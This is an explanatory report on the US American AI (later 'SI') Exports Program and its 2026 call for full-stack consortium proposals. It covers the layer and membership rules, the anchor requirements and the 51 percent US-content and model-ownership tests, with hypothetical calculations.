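# The American AI Exports Program and the 2026 Call for Proposals

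## What the Commerce Department asked for, and where the request came from

The American AI Exports Program is a US government program that helps American companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) abroad in complete packages, from data center chips to the software a hospital or ministry uses. On 1 April 2026 the Department of Commerce, which runs the program, invited groups of companies to propose packages by 30 June and offered to promote accepted packages to foreign governments and businesses. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), the department accepted 33 packages on 16 November and would open a second route, for single deals, on 30 November.

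The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms of the invitation. A consortium here is a group of companies that together can supply a whole package. It needs no particular legal form and has no size limit. "Pre-set" means that the group is a standing team, ready to sell to foreign markets in general, and can apply without a particular buyer in mind.

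Acceptance, which the department calls designation, puts a package on a menu that American officials show to foreign buyers. Unlike in many calls for proposals, the US government itself buys nothing. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a news agency report on the November list, describes the benefit as access to government support, without an export contract.

### What a stack is

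Engineers call a set of technologies a stack when each layer depends on the one below. For example, a clinic's chatbot is an application that passes patients' questions to an AI model, the program that composes the answers. The model runs on specialized chips in a data center, often one whose capacity a cloud company rents out. The system also needs people to gather and label the data it relies on and to keep intruders out.

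Commerce counts five layers: hardware and related infrastructure, data pipelines and labeling, models, security, and applications. A full-stack package includes something from each, so a foreign buyer could in principle get the whole system from one American-led team.

### The Action Plan and Executive Order 14320

The idea comes from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's general statement of AI policy, published by the White House in July 2025. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, a think-tank explainer, reproduces the passage on exports, which called for Commerce to gather proposals for full-stack packages from industry consortia and choose among them. Other parts of the government would then help close deals "that meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, says the intended customers were American allies. The plan warned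 that other countries would otherwise "turn to our rivals", a phrase the law firm Steptoe quoted in its summary.

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to carry this out. According to the opening section of the order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), Trump wanted the world to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models" as well as buy American products.

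The department later summarized the order's instructions in a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and announcements. The Commerce Secretary had to set up the program and issue a public call to industry-led consortia. Under the order, each proposal must

- include a full-stack package;
- name the countries or regional blocs it is meant for;
- explain in outline who will build, own and operate the data centers;
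- list the federal support the group wants;
- comply with US export controls, with the rules on American investment abroad, and with the policies on who may use the technology.

The Secretary then chooses, after consulting other agencies, and the chosen packages get priority access to federal financing and other help.

The order left many details open. On hardware, for instance, Trump asked only for a description of whether, and to what extent, the equipment is American-made. Commerce added the 51 percent figure, which appears in most accounts of the program, when it wrote the call for proposals.

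An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot appropriate money or override a statute. The order therefore directs the agencies that finance exports to use the tools they already have, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". The program organizes existing loans, guarantees and diplomatic help around a new kind of product. It is unclear whether that is enough to change what foreign buyers do.

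The policy's two stated aims, which the department repeated in the call, are to preserve and extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. A sale can serve both aims or only the first. If a country whose data centers already run on American chips buys more of them through the program, American companies gain, but no Chinese supplier loses anything. A sale advances the second aim only if the buyer might otherwise have chosen an adversary's technology. The department seems to have seen the difference, since it required every applicant to identify the foreign competition in its target markets.

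Officials have also cited a more ordinary commercial purpose. When the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that the call was open, William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, spoke of supporting "high-value U.S. jobs". This purpose is easier to meet than the other two because any additional export might count toward it.

### From the order to the call

The order gave Commerce 90 days to establish the program, as Steptoe noted, and Commerce announced the launch on the ninetieth day, 21 October 2025. Applications were not yet open, and the department said it would first ask the public how the program should work. It also promised a website, AIexports.gov, and a dedicated export team.

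On 28 October the Commerce Department issued a request for information, a formal invitation to comment before an agency settles its plans. It had 28 numbered questions, including whether each consortium should have to name a lead company and when a foreign firm might take part, for example as "a country's national champion". The department also asked whether the program should help American companies that belong to no consortium, and what it would gain or lose by choosing many groups or few.

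Some ideas from these questions reappear in the call. Every consortium must name an "anchor member", a US company that leads the group and files its proposal. "National Champion Enterprise" became the formal label for a foreign firm that the department allows, by exception, to take a leading part in a package for its home country. The department had raised both ideas itself in the questions, so their presence in the call doesn't show that commenters produced these rules.

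Comments were originally due on 28 November, the day after Thanksgiving. On 17 November the department announced more time "in Response to Industry Requests", according to the list in the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. The agency's official notice, *Request for Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2025), moved the deadline to 13 December, citing complaints about "challenging timing". It appeared in print on 1 December, after the first deadline had passed. The government's public comment site received 238 comments, but the total may be higher because the department also accepted comments through AIexports.gov.

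The official record of the program contains nothing from the next three months. On 16 March 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that a call would open on 1 April and run for 90 days. The department presented two kinds of consortium as part of the same call. Pre-set consortia would cover every layer and keep a standing offer, while on-demand consortia would form around one foreign opportunity and supply only the layers that deal needed.

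The call that opened on 1 April was narrower. It invited only pre-set consortia and left on-demand consortia to "future Federal Register notices, program guidance, or both". A company whose customer wanted only chips and cloud services, for example, could not enter the program on its own that spring. It had to join a full-stack team or wait, and the wait turned out to be eight months. The 78 applications therefore show how many teams were willing to assemble a complete offer, but not how many had a foreign deal to pursue.

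The notice appeared in the printed Federal Register on Friday 10 April, nine days into the filing period. The delay probably mattered little to applicants, who could already find the text through the department's 1 April release. But it explains why some accounts place the start of the program in the second week of April. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*, for example, was prompted by the printed notice and described the result as a catalog of AI tools with special export status.

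The call opened a little more than eight months after the order was signed. The first designations came almost sixteen months after the order.

### Who does what in the government

Two branches of the Commerce Department matter here, and they have nearly opposite jobs.

The International Trade Administration wrote the request for information and issued the call for proposals. The agency also enforces trade laws, but its role in this program is to promote exports. It has staff in more than 100 places in the United States and in 80 markets abroad, and its Commercial Service and Advocacy Center help American firms find foreign customers and win contracts.

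The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports. Before shipping some technologies to a foreign customer, a company must apply to the bureau for an export license, which is the government's permission to send a particular technology to a particular destination or user. Advanced AI chips are the best-known example. The bureau can refuse a license or attach conditions to it.

For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted to another user. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive the chips in those countries without a license, provided that the government receives certain reports. An American-owned data center in Malaysia can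 therefore face different rules from a Malaysian-owned one for the same chip.

The bureau scheduled that rule for publication on 19 November, three days after the department published its list of 33 packages for promotion abroad. One office may be introducing a company in the program to a ministry in Jakarta while another decides whether the company's chips can go there. The call requires applicants to identify which of their goods, destinations and users may raise export-control questions. Designation can move a license application up the queue, but the bureau may still reject it.

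The same November rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. The government never enforced it, and the bureau had announced its end in May 2025, two months before Trump signed the export order. The November rule makes clear that other limits remained.

A third body, the National AI Center, receives proposals for the government, which companies file through the program's website, and coordinates their handling. Commerce created a web page for the center on 20 March 2026, less than two weeks before the call opened. That page, the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), describes the center as the "primary national gateway" for selling this technology abroad, but also as something the department "is establishing", so it may have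 been receiving applications while still being set up.

The Secretary of Commerce chooses the packages but must first consult the Departments of State, Energy and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The order makes the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency committee under the Secretary of State, responsible for coordinating funding. The lenders and investors named in the Action Plan, including the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation, have their own statutes and standards. Commerce can refer a consortium to them but cannot commit their funds.

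### From "AI" to "SI"

Anyone who looks up the program now will find it under another name, the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

The change began with an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the order's purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order covers agencies' official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). It leaves existing legal definitions unchanged, at least for now, as Dickey pointed out the next day in *AI by any other name?*

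Commerce's publications show fairly closely when the name changed. On 6 July, when it counted the applications, the department still wrote "American AI Exports Program". The center's web page, now titled "National SI Center", was last changed on 2 October, so the new name was in place there within three days of the order. The banner picture on the page is still described as "Picture of the National AI Center Building". By 16 November the department was using the new name for the whole program.

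The "superintelligence" rebrand changed neither the program nor the products. Stan and IANS both describe the November designations as carrying out Trump's original export order, and the 33 packages came out of the call that opened in April. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Salesforce, one of the chosen companies, is offering foreign buyers its cloud service, data management tools, AI models and software agents. Giella also found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

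## The full-stack package and the companies that supply it

A team that applied in the spring of 2026 had to offer foreign buyers something in each of five layers. The International Trade Administration defined the layers briefly in its call for proposals, and the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page, on the program's website, describes them in plainer words:

1. Hardware and related infrastructure covers data centers and their cooling, chips, servers, storage, networking equipment and cloud services. A rack of servers with AI chips inside belongs here.
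2. Data pipelines and labeling systems are the tools for collecting, cleaning and preparing data. One example is a platform on which radiologists mark tumors in scans, so that a model can learn to find them.
3. AI models and systems can be large general-purpose models or specialized ones, such as a model that estimates harvests from satellite images.
4. Security measures protect the models, the data and the equipment. A product in this layer might block attempts to copy a model or to trick it into revealing private records.
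5. Applications put AI to work on a real task in a field such as healthcare, finance or farming. A tax office's program for picking out suspicious returns is an application.

The department lists only physical equipment under hardware on its website, but in the call it also includes cloud services. A team can therefore fill the hardware layer with rented computing and ship no machines. On the website, an application can be a "software or hardware product", so a crop-spraying drone might count as an application.

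The department said in the call that it would interpret the layers "expansively" so that teams could propose products that work in practice. It set no minimum value for any layer, so a team selling $200 million of servers could probably meet the data requirement with a modest data-cleaning tool.

This gives applicants some choice about where to list a product. Software that reads customs forms, for example, combines a model with an application, so its seller could plausibly list it in either layer. The choice can matter because the membership rules apply layer by layer. The department's presumption about US content, set at 51 percent of value, applies only to the hardware layer.

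### Who has to join

In each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. Smaller suppliers can stay outside it as subcontractors. Goods are valued at their ex-factory price, before freight, import duties and dealer markup, and services at their contract value. One company may cover several layers. It may also belong to several consortia and play a different role in each.

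Prairie Scan, a hypothetical Iowa company, makes an app that identifies crop diseases from farmers' phone photos. It wants to offer a package to agriculture ministries in East Africa. The ministries would keep farmers' records on their own servers and rent cloud capacity to analyze the photos.

| Layer | Suppliers and value | Who must join |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Cloud company, $33 million; server maker, $30 million; networking company, $5 million | Cloud company |
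| Data | Labeling company, $4 million; Prairie Scan, $2 million | Labeling company |
| Models | Model developer, $12 million | Model developer |
| Security | Security company, $6 million; cloud company, $1 million | Security company |
| Applications | Prairie Scan, $15 million | Prairie Scan |

The ministries might pay $36 million for the servers by the time they arrive, more than they would pay for cloud services. But the servers count at their ex-factory price of $30 million, while the cloud contract counts in full, so the cloud company has to join and the server maker doesn't.

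The labeling company also has to join, even if it would rather remain a subcontractor. Its $4 million contract is smaller than the networking company's, but it is the largest supplier of data services, while the networking company is only the third-largest supplier in its own layer. If the labeling company refuses, Prairie Scan can look for a replacement or move a little more than $1 million of the labeling in-house. The second option would make Prairie Scan the largest supplier of data services, so the labeling company could stay on as a subcontractor.

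Applicants have to describe how they will fill the layers, including the two largest suppliers from outside the consortium in hardware, data and applications. In this case, those would include the server maker and the networking company. But the department also says elsewhere in the call that applicants need to identify outside subcontractors only when needed to calculate US hardware content. The two instructions are hard to reconcile, so a cautious applicant would name the suppliers.

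It's less clear how to count the chips inside a rented data center. The cloud company bought them from a chipmaker, but the ministry is buying a service. If the whole service counts as one contract, the cloud company is the supplier, but if the chips count separately, the chipmaker might be the largest supplier in the layer and have to join. The call refers applicants to Commerce's existing export assistance guidance for the valuation method, but doesn't work through a case like this.

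### Who can lead

Prairie Scan supplies only about 16 percent of its package by value, but it could still be the anchor member, since the call has no rule that the largest supplier must lead. An anchor must meet three conditions:

- It must affirm that it has experience of providing products or services internationally and can manage delivery in several countries.
- It must be an American company with its principal place of business in the United States, and it can't have a foreign ultimate parent.
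- It must not be based in a country of concern, such as China, or be under majority ownership or control from one.

If a Dutch seed company bought Prairie Scan, the second condition would rule out Prairie Scan as anchor, even if its staff, software and headquarters all stayed in Iowa. Prairie Scan could remain a member, subject to the limits on foreign participation, and the cloud company could take over as leader. The first condition would prevent a startup that had sold only to American farmers from leading a consortium, though it could still join one.

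The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* state that the department expects members to have agreements with one another. It encourages anchors to describe these agreements or provide other evidence, but does not require each member's written consent. A package's place on the department's menu therefore doesn't by itself show that every company in the package has signed a commitment to deliver its part.

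Members also remain subject to antitrust law. If two competing cloud companies join the same consortium, designation does not allow them to agree on prices.

### What Salesforce is offering

Salesforce, best known for software that companies use to keep track of their customers, leads one of the 33 packages that Commerce accepted in November. Stan describes the package's main products. It runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, which corresponds to the hardware layer. Informatica, a data-management business that Salesforce bought in 2025, handles data governance. The package includes Salesforce's own xGen models and some from other companies. Agentforce, a platform for software agents that carry out tasks, comes closest to the application layer.

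Stan names no product or supplier for security, the remaining layer. Salesforce must have offered something for it, because Commerce required all five layers, and the other products may have security features built in. But a foreign ministry reading this description couldn't tell what would protect its data or which company would be responsible if the protection failed.

The hardware layer is also unclear. Stan writes that Hyperforce runs on US infrastructure, which could mean data centers on American soil or American-owned data centers anywhere. A government that wants its citizens' records to stay in the country would probably ask early on which is meant. The description also names no chipmaker or data center operator. If Salesforce rents most of its computing from another cloud company, that company might be the largest hardware supplier and therefore a member of the consortium.

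Two smaller open questions are whether data governance satisfies the data layer and how many developers supply the outside models. Data governance usually means controlling who can use data and keeping it accurate, rather than labeling it, but it could qualify under an expansive reading. The outside models' owners matter because Commerce applies a separate 51 percent test to model ownership.

Commerce received more detail than the public description provides. Applicants had to describe their members, suppliers and arrangements for running the system, and they could ask the department to keep commercial information confidential. The public description is enough to identify Salesforce's main products, but a buyer would need much more information to compare the package with a rival's.

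### Pre-set and on-demand teams

Salesforce's consortium and the other 32 are pre-set teams. An on-demand team can be much smaller, since it only has to cover one deal. Suppose Kenya's agriculture ministry already had servers and a disease-spotting app, but wanted a better model and someone to secure it. The model developer and the security company from the Prairie Scan example could form an on-demand team of two.

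Prairie Scan's full consortium could make the same sale. In the call, Commerce requires a pre-set team to cover all five layers "even if any individual transaction later uses only a subset". A buyer can choose a single layer under either route, but the routes differ in what companies must assemble before applying.

The on-demand route was due to open on 30 November. The IANS and Stan accounts give no closing date and don't explain what evidence of a deal Commerce wants. They also leave it unclear whether the anchor conditions and the largest-supplier rule apply to these teams.

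It is also unclear whether companies or the government must find the deals. The program's website describes an on-demand team as a response to a "specific, identified export opportunity" without specifying who identifies it. If companies must bring their own deals, the route will mostly suit those that already have foreign customers. It could also help companies without foreign customers if American officials find opportunities and invite teams to respond.

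The on-demand route was due to open only five days before 5 December, too recently to judge the response. In the spring, the department aimed to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. On the same timetable, decisions on the first on-demand applications might not come until February 2027.

The new route may also make it harder to tell whether the program leads to additional sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. An on-demand applicant that already has a buyer may be close to a sale before the government gets involved. Government help might still decide whether the sale happens if the buyer is also talking to a Chinese supplier or the deal depends on a loan,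 but officials would need to check this case by case.

### Does a package need all five layers?

The requirement makes the most sense for an inexperienced buyer. If a health ministry that had never run an AI system bought each layer separately, it would have to work out which chips could run the model and whether the model would work with the hospital software. If the system then failed, each supplier could blame another. A complete offer moves much of this work to the sellers, who know more about it.

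But how much the ministry benefits depends on the contract. The anchor is the US government's single point of contact, but Commerce doesn't require it to be responsible to the buyer for the other members' work. Commerce asks only for a high-level explanation of who will build, own, operate, deliver and support the package. A ministry that signed separate contracts with five members of a consortium would still have to coordinate them, though it would have some reason to think that their products worked together.

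The other main argument concerns China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made a version of it in its 2025 response to the department's request for comments. It wrote that competitors in many emerging markets combine infrastructure with cheap loans, in ways that can tie a government to "a single, high-risk provider". If American companies offer only parts, a government may choose a competitor's complete system even if some of the American parts are better. A full-stack American package could remove this disadvantage.

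The offers CCIA describes include a loan as well as infrastructure, though, and adding layers to an American package doesn't provide a loan. For a government short of capital, the loan may matter more than the infrastructure. CCIA itself argued that export financing and cheap lending would be among the more effective kinds of help in developing markets. The five-layer rule therefore seems to address only part of the Chinese advantage.

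Many other buyers already have most of what they need. CCIA wrote that infrastructure in Japan, South Korea and the European Union is mature, and that complicated regulation is the bigger obstacle there. A Tokyo bank that already rents cloud capacity and employs data engineers may only want a model, and it can still buy just that layer from a pre-set package. But before American officials will present the model as part of the menu, its developer has to find partners in hardware, data, security and applications, or cover those layers itself, even if those partners would add nothing to the sale.

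Selling a complete system can also conflict with leaving the customer free to change it later. CCIA wanted the Commerce Department to favor products that work with other companies' technology, so that customers could avoid being locked in to one vendor. In the call, Commerce listed cybersecurity among the factors it would consider when choosing packages, but not compatibility with other companies' products. A consortium could still offer that compatibility, and a sensible buyer would ask about it.

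### What CCIA asked for

CCIA, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, such as Google and Meta, wanted looser rules, as small firms did. Its comment said that many of its members compete fiercely and that leading companies already form alliances that change with the product and market. A fixed consortium can be awkward for companies that work together on one deal and compete for the next.

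| CCIA's request | The spring 2026 call |
|---|---|
| Read the stack broadly, and add layers for services (such as access to a model over the internet) and devices (such as phones and robots) | Broad reading of five layers, with no added layers |
| Allow partnerships for single projects as well as formal consortia | No set legal form, but single-deal teams had to wait for a later route |
| Let a firm apply alone if it can deliver or integrate the whole stack | No minimum number of members; one member may cover several layers |
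| Let firms take part at one layer only | Possible only within a team that covers all five |
| Make it easy to change members, for example through a yearly or twice-yearly review | No procedure for changing the members of an accepted package |
| Explain how members share liability and what they must report | One anchor as contact, but no rules on sharing liability |

CCIA got much of the flexibility it wanted in how companies organize themselves, but less in what they had to offer. The wording on the number of members seems to allow a consortium with only one, although Commerce elsewhere describes pre-set consortia as "teams of AI companies". In practice, a company applying alone would have to be the largest supplier in every layer. Salesforce may come close, since its own products make up most of what Stan describes.

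The lack of a procedure for changing members could become a problem fairly soon. New AI models come out every few months, and Prairie Scan might want to replace its model developer within a year of being accepted. Without a rule, it can't know whether it would keep its place on the menu or have to apply again. CCIA had suggested that Commerce reassess only the parts of a package affected by a change of members.

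It's hard to say how much CCIA influenced the single-deal route, which opened the way to one-layer applications. The department had already raised the idea of helping companies outside consortia, and many others commented too.

### Small specialists

A company that sells in only one layer needs partners to enter a pre-set consortium, and this is harder for a small company. Suppose the labeling company in the example wanted to lead its own package. It would need international experience to qualify as anchor, and it would have to persuade a cloud company, a model developer and others to join. It would also have to pay its own application costs, which the government doesn't reimburse. The cloud company would have the stronger position in negotiations over roles and prices, because it could easily find another labeling company or perhaps do the labeling itself.

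Some of the rules make this less of a problem. The call doesn't limit members to one consortium, so a cloud company can join the labeling company's team without giving up its own. A small company can also supply a larger company's package as a subcontractor. It might win some business that way, but it would have less control over which countries the package was for and how the anchor presented it.

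The International Trade Administration counted 78 applications in July, so many teams formed despite the five-layer rule. The number of different companies that took part is unclear from this count, since one company can appear in several applications. IANS counted 19 anchor companies for the 33 consortia whose packages were accepted, so some companies anchor more than one consortium.

Not all the anchors have products in every layer. Palo Alto Networks specializes in security and Snowflake in data, and both lead consortia, but they are large companies with foreign customers and well-known products. Armada (2026), a San Francisco infrastructure company far smaller than Microsoft or IBM, announced its selection as "a priority team leader" on 16 November, which shows that a small specialist can lead a consortium. The objection, however, is about specialists that tried to find partners and gave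 up, and their number is unknown.

The on-demand route does not require partners in every layer, but it does require an identified deal. A small company with neither a full team nor a foreign buyer may therefore find both routes difficult. It can still use Commerce's ordinary export services, which the department says continue alongside the program, but using them does not put the company on the program's menu.

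## The two 51 percent tests: hardware content and model ownership

Two of the five layers have a 51 percent test. For the hardware layer, the Commerce Department looks at how much of the total value comes from manufacturing in the United States. For the model layer, it looks at who owns and controls the company that holds the model's intellectual property.

Commerce does not require a foreign company's products to be 51 percent American for it to join a consortium, although a common summary of the program merges the two tests into such a rule. A Norwegian company that sells data-labeling software faces neither test, because it supplies neither hardware nor a model. If it sold Norwegian-made cooling equipment instead, the equipment would lower the US share of the hardware layer, but the layer as a whole could still reach 51 percent.

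The mistake is understandable because other export programs assess products individually. On some trade missions, the International Trade Administration lets companies promote goods made abroad only if the goods carry a US firm's name and have at least 51 percent US content. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export lender, requires each product to have more than 50 percent US content, according to EXIM's *U.S. Product Content*.

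### Calculating the hardware share

The hardware test uses a weighted average. For each item, the applicant multiplies the value by the share that is US content, adds up the results, and divides by the total value of the layer:

US share of the layer = (v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₙsₙ) ÷ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here v is the value of an item and s is its US share. A hypothetical package contains $100 million of hardware, mostly accelerators, the specialized chips that do the bulk of an AI system's calculations.

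| Item | Value | US share | US content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $60 million | 40% | $24 million |
| Servers | $15 million | 60% | $9 million |
| Networking | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Cooling and power | $15 million | 90% | $13.5 million |
| Total | $100 million | 51.5% | $51.5 million |

The package passes, although neither the accelerators nor the networking equipment would reach 51 percent alone. If the networking supplier were a Finnish company whose equipment had only 45 percent US content, the total would be exactly 51 percent and the package would still pass.

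But if the accelerators' US share were 35 percent rather than 40, the total would fall to 48.5 percent. The result depends mostly on accelerators because they make up so much of the value. With the other items unchanged, their US share must be at least about 39.2 percent for the total to reach 51 percent.

A team at 48.5 percent could reach 51 percent without changing its accelerators. It could switch to networking equipment with 75 percent US content, or add about $6.5 million of cooling and power equipment with the same 90 percent US content, if buyers needed it. A dollar of American pumps counts as much as a dollar of American chips, so a team can pass the test even if no chip production has moved to the United States.

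So it matters which items belong in the layer. Without the cooling and power equipment, the original package would have $38 million of US content in $85 million of hardware, or 44.7 percent. Commerce lists cooling on the program's website but not in the call, and lists power equipment in neither. But the call's list isn't exhaustive, and the department promised to read the layers broadly.

In its response to the request for information, SEMI (2025), a trade association for the chip manufacturing industry, asked Commerce to treat chipmaking technology, older types of chips, and energy and environmental control systems as a foundation of the AI stack. It also asked the department to admit vetted foreign companies and to judge proposals by criteria in line with CHIPS for America, the federal program that subsidizes domestic chip factories. SEMI sent these comments in December 2025, before Commerce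 published the 51 percent figure, and its summary of them doesn't mention US content, so they aren't evidence that the chip industry supported or opposed the test.

A pre-set team has no particular buyer yet, so it also has to estimate how much of each item it will sell. If a ministry later ordered only the accelerators from the package above, the US share of that sale would be 40 percent. The call has no procedure for repeating the calculation at each sale.

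### What happens below 51 percent

Commerce will presume that a proposal that reaches 51 percent satisfies the US-content part of the national interest determination, the Secretary's overall judgment on whether to accept a package. The applicant only has to demonstrate the figure "through reasonable efforts", which seems to allow some uncertainty about where components came from.

The presumption doesn't guarantee designation. A package with 80 percent US content could still fail because of weak cybersecurity, for example. A package below 51 percent isn't automatically disqualified either, according to section IX of the International Trade Administration's call. If officials find that the US share is too low, they may ask the applicant for changes, such as replacing the networking equipment in the example above.

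Section IV, on content and ownership, is harder to reconcile with this. In it, the agency wrote that the hardware provision is "also required" unless the department makes a case-by-case exception, and it linked that exception to foreign National Champion Enterprises. Under a literal reading, an all-American team with 48.5 percent US content would miss the 51 percent threshold and have no foreign champion through which to claim the exception.

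Law firms describe the rule differently:

- Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) treats 51 percent as the level at which Commerce presumes that a proposal meets the content component.
- Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) also describes a presumption for hardware, but a requirement for model ownership.
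- Pillsbury (2026) writes that a proposal "must demonstrate" 51 percent US hardware content, subject to the exception for foreign champions, and doesn't mention the presumption.

Sections IV and IX fit together fairly well if section IV requires adequate US content and 51 percent is the surest way to show it. On Pillsbury's stricter reading, the assurance in section IX would help only packages with a foreign champion. That is possible, but the agency didn't limit the assurance to those packages, and it would have little reason to offer applicants a presumption if it meant to impose a minimum.

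An older Commerce policy also supports the more lenient reading. The department's Advocacy Center, which lobbies foreign governments for American bidders, presumes that its help is in the national interest if US goods and services make up at least 50 percent of a bid. The International Trade Administration's *Policy Requirements for U.S. Advocacy* allows the center to support a bid below that level and refuse one above it. The new program's wording is similar enough that it was probably written with this policy in mind.

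The Advocacy Center also lists reasons for supporting a bid with less US content, including a large dollar value of American exports and the economic impossibility of buying certain goods in the United States. An AI exporter could make both arguments about chips. But Commerce didn't include this list in the call, so a team at 48.5 percent can't be sure which arguments would work. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the team to add 2.5 percentage points of US content if it could do so cheaply.

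The older policy is easier for software companies to meet because it counts the whole bid rather than just the hardware. Suppose the team at 48.5 percent also sold $40 million of entirely American models, security and applications. The US share of the $140 million package would be about 63 percent, above the Advocacy Center's threshold. The extra $40 million wouldn't count toward the AI program's hardware test.

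### An American chip from a Taiwanese factory

So far, the accelerators' US share has been a given. In practice, it may be the hardest number to calculate.

Commerce defines US content as the percentage of value "originating from U.S.-based manufacturing". That value includes the costs of US inputs, US assembly, and US services associated with the manufacturing. The call refers applicants to the International Trade Administration's *Eligibility for Commercial Service Assistance* for the definition. That policy sets out which exporters the agency's staff may help.

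Suppose engineers in California design an accelerator and a factory in Taiwan makes it. Circuit boards from Ohio and final assembly in Texas count as US content, but the Taiwanese factory's work does not. How to treat the design is much less clear.

An applicant could argue that design is a service associated with manufacturing, since no factory can make a chip without a design. But the definition begins with manufacturing in the United States, and this chip's main manufacturing happens in Taiwan. A strict official could say that the California engineers' work doesn't count because it was a US service for foreign manufacturing.

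This problem predates the AI program. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Manufacturing?* (2017) describes laws that grant benefits based on the country where a product is physically transformed, such as by molding, cutting or assembly. It notes that a growing share of manufacturing-related jobs seems to be in other activities, including software development and business services.

For chips, the excluded work may be what American companies do best. Isaacs (2025) told the Senate Finance Committee, citing an industry report, that US-headquartered companies lead in chip design, design software and core intellectual property, which the report called "key value-add segments" of the supply chain.

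An invented accelerator with a factory price of $30,000 shows how much depends on the definition:

| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Making the chip in Taiwan | $3,000 |
| Packaging it in Taiwan | $3,000 |
| Memory from South Korea | $4,000 |
| US-made parts, assembly and testing | $2,000 |
| US research, design and administration | $6,000 |
| The US designer's profit | $12,000 |

These accelerators could replace the ones in the $100 million package at the same total cost of $60 million, with everything else unchanged. There are at least three ways to do the calculation.

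| What counts as US content | Accelerator's US share | Hardware layer's US share |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, assembly and testing | 6.7% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus research, design and administration | 26.7% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus profit | 66.7% | 67.5% |

The package reaches 51 percent only if the designer's profit counts. The definition also leaves this unclear, because it starts from value, which normally includes profit, but then lists costs. Real prices will differ from these, but a chip designer with high profits and a foreign manufacturer would face the same uncertainty.

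Licensing raises a similar question. If a Taiwanese company builds servers to an American company's design and pays a royalty for each one, the royalty is American income, but it is doubtful that it is value from American manufacturing. The department's FAQs don't cover the calculation.

EXIM's rule is clearer on some of these points. It counts research and administrative costs but excludes profit. The hypothetical accelerator would therefore have $8,000 of US content in $18,000 of costs, or about 44 percent, which is too little for the bank's ordinary standard. For deals below 51 percent in certain strategic industries, EXIM's *Sub-51% U.S. Content Criteria* requires the exporter to meet at least one of seven further factors and explain how the deal would meaningfully expand US jobs over the next three to five years. A team could pass a generous reading of Commerce's test and still have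 to justify its US content again when it asked EXIM for a loan.

In 2026, American designers of AI chips still depend heavily on factories in Taiwan, although TSMC, the largest Taiwanese chipmaker, also produces advanced chips in Arizona. According to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in US manufacturing, including chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has reportedly said that the aim is to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States, which would still leave most of it abroad.

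If the designer had the hypothetical chip made in Arizona for the same $3,000 but still packaged it in Taiwan, the hardware layer's US share would rise from 31.5 to 37.5 percent on the narrowest reading. Counting research, design and administration would bring it to 49.5 percent, just below the required 51 percent. For this export package, whether Commerce counts American design and profit matters more than whether the chip is made in Taiwan or Arizona.

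Two accelerators of the same model can also have different US shares if the designer uses factories in both places. A team with a standing offer may not know which ones it will ship next year, so it would have to use an average or ask its supplier for an estimate. "Reasonable efforts" would presumably matter in this sort of case.

### Rented computing

Cloud services are even harder to fit into a definition based on manufacturing. Commerce includes them in the hardware layer, and the test covers the whole layer. But cloud customers pay for electricity, staff, buildings and software as well as the use of machines.

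Prairie Scan, the hypothetical crop-disease company, planned to offer a $33 million cloud contract, $30 million of servers and $5 million of networking equipment. If the servers have 60 percent US content and the networking equipment 50 percent, they contribute $20.5 million between them. The result then depends on the cloud contract:

- If Commerce treats the contract as entirely American because an American company provides the service, the US share is 78.7 percent.
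- If Commerce gives it no US content because renting out computers isn't manufacturing, the share is 30.1 percent.
- If Commerce leaves the contract out of the calculation and looks only at equipment, the share is 58.6 percent.

The department could also assess the origin of the machines in the data center that the contract covers. Prairie Scan would then pass if at least 43 percent of the contract's value counted as US content. The cloud company would have to trace the origin of equipment that it may have bought years earlier and uses for many customers, and decide what share of the price to assign to that equipment.

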